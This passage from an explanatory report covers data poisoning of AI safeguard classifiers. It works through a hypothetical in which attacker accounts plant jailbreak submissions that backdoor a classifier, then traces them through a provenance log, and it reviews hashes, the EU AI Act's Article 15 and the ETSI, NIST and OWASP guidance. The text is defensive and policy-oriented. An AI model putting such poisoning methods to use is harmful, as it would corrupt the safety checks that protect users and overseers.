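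The company puts the May version back into service while it investigates. The analyst then looks up everything else the three accounts posted. Together they posted 45 of the 900 jailbreaks, and those 45 produced 150 variants. The company removes all 150, not only the 60 about law, because the others may have a purpose that nobody has spotted yet. It keeps the remaining 3,250 new examples.

The analyst also searches older batches and finds two jailbreaks from the same accounts in the May data. The May version might therefore contain a weaker flaw, so the company goes back to the April version until it has a replacement.

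Staff also remove the older variants and retrain from the original base model rather than the June weights, because further training on clean data may not remove what the model has learned. They then repeat the 200 law questions and the usual tests. If the new version blocks about three questions, the removed examples were probably the cause. If it still blocks most of them, some of the poison came from a source they haven't identified.

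Without the log, the company would have to read all 3,400 new examples or discard them, and discarding them would also remove its protection against that month's real jailbreaks. The log would help less if the attacker had used 45 accounts instead of three. The analyst would then have to look for other links between the accounts, such as similar wording or a shared creation date.

### A known source is not a safe one

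Provenance records show where an example came from, but not whether it is harmless. The investigation above began with a visible fault, but a backdoor prompts no complaints, so the company may never have a reason to open the log. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

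Hashes and signatures have the same limit for data as for model files. NCSC-NZ points out that they can't reveal changes made before publication. If an attacker's picture was already on the website when the publisher compiled the list, its hash will match. The 2025 advice to require certificates from suppliers has this weakness too, because the supplier certifies only that the data contains no *known* compromised material. Inspecting the data may not help either, since Draganov and colleagues' answers looked ordinary.

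The agencies' first recommendation, to use data from trusted, authoritative sources, is the hardest to follow for a safeguard classifier. A developer can't collect jailbreaks only from such sources, because the people who write jailbreaks are trying to defeat the classifier. The provenance record should mark this material as hostile from the start, so that stricter checks and lower caps apply to it automatically.

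In the 2026 guide, the agencies prefer real data to generated data because generation can introduce biases. This is sensible for most models, but real harmful requests come from the very people a safeguard classifier has to stop. A developer who worries mainly about poisoning might reasonably prefer synthetic requests from a model they chose, provided they trust that model.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

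Some of this is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components (model poisoning). Model poisoning would include tampering with a base model.

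The article doesn't mention provenance, hashes or signatures, so a developer can choose other measures. It also leaves open how much protection is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped their analysis would help those drafting the technical standards meant to fill in the details.

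The duty in Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the amending regulation, which was published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. The regulation came into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it will apply from August 2, 2028.

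Whether a safeguard classifier falls under Article 15 depends mostly on the product around it. A classifier that screens requests to a general chatbot is probably not high-risk, because that is not one of the law's listed high-risk uses. If a company puts the same classifier inside a system that ranks job applicants, the whole system has to meet the requirements, and the company would have to consider how someone could poison the classifier. A classifier that stops an LLM from giving dangerous commands to a medical device might count as a safety component, which could make it high-risk in its own right. Article 15 doesn't mention safeguard classifiers, so these are interpretations of the law's general categories.

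The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers someone who breaks into a data store, but it is less clear whether it covers a paid annotator or a person whom the developer invited to submit jailbreaks. The later sentence on data poisoning has no such wording, so a cautious developer would plan for both kinds of attacker.

The article also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This could apply to a classifier that is retrained on disputes over what it blocked, although it is unclear from the article whether a monthly update counts as continuing to learn.

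Article 55 of the Act sets separate security rules for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Regulators may therefore care about a frontier developer's classifier even where Article 15 doesn't apply.

### The voluntary texts

Companies outside the high-risk categories can choose among several voluntary texts. One is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It classifies attacks on AI, including data poisoning, and ways to reduce them. Its main purpose is to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it is more useful for describing a threat than for deciding what to log.

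ETSI, a European standards body, gives the most specific guidance on records. Under its December 2025 standard, developers "shall" document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. They "should" record at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time. ETSI explains that developers can then check whether a reported poisoning attack has reached their data.

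Several of its other provisions suit a classifier that changes often. Developers shall repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback. They shall train models in a separate environment where people have only the access they need. Operators should be able to restore a known good version, as the company in the example did when it went back to April's classifier.

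National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption doesn't oblige any company to follow it. A customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. The UK government plans to align its voluntary code on AI security with the standard, according to WiredGov.

*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is the shortest of these texts. It is an entry in a list of the ten main risks for LLM products, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that writes security guides for software developers. It recommends tracking where data came from and how it has changed, vetting data suppliers, keeping every version of a dataset, and isolating unverified sources. It also suggests using a "bill of materials", which lists a model's components in a standard format that software can search. The entry doesn't explain how to set a cap or when to retrain, so a small team would have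 to work those out.

### How many developers keep such records

There is little evidence about how widely developers follow any of this. No public survey appears to cover safeguard classifiers. The best available figures come from the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied.

Only two of the 13 datasets in the researchers' table came with hashes of the images. Even for those two, most people downloaded the images without a hash check. The researchers looked at the six most popular download programs for each dataset, and only one of the six verified the hashes. For one of the datasets, the user had to run the check separately.

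After the researchers contacted the publishers, six more datasets added hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes. According to the researchers, the publishers of LAION-400M made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

The same gap makes it hard to judge how common poisoning is, because a company that keeps no record of its data sources would have trouble recognising an attack and even more trouble documenting it for others. NCSC-NZ says that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names none of them. Bursztein's account of the attempts against Gmail is more specific.
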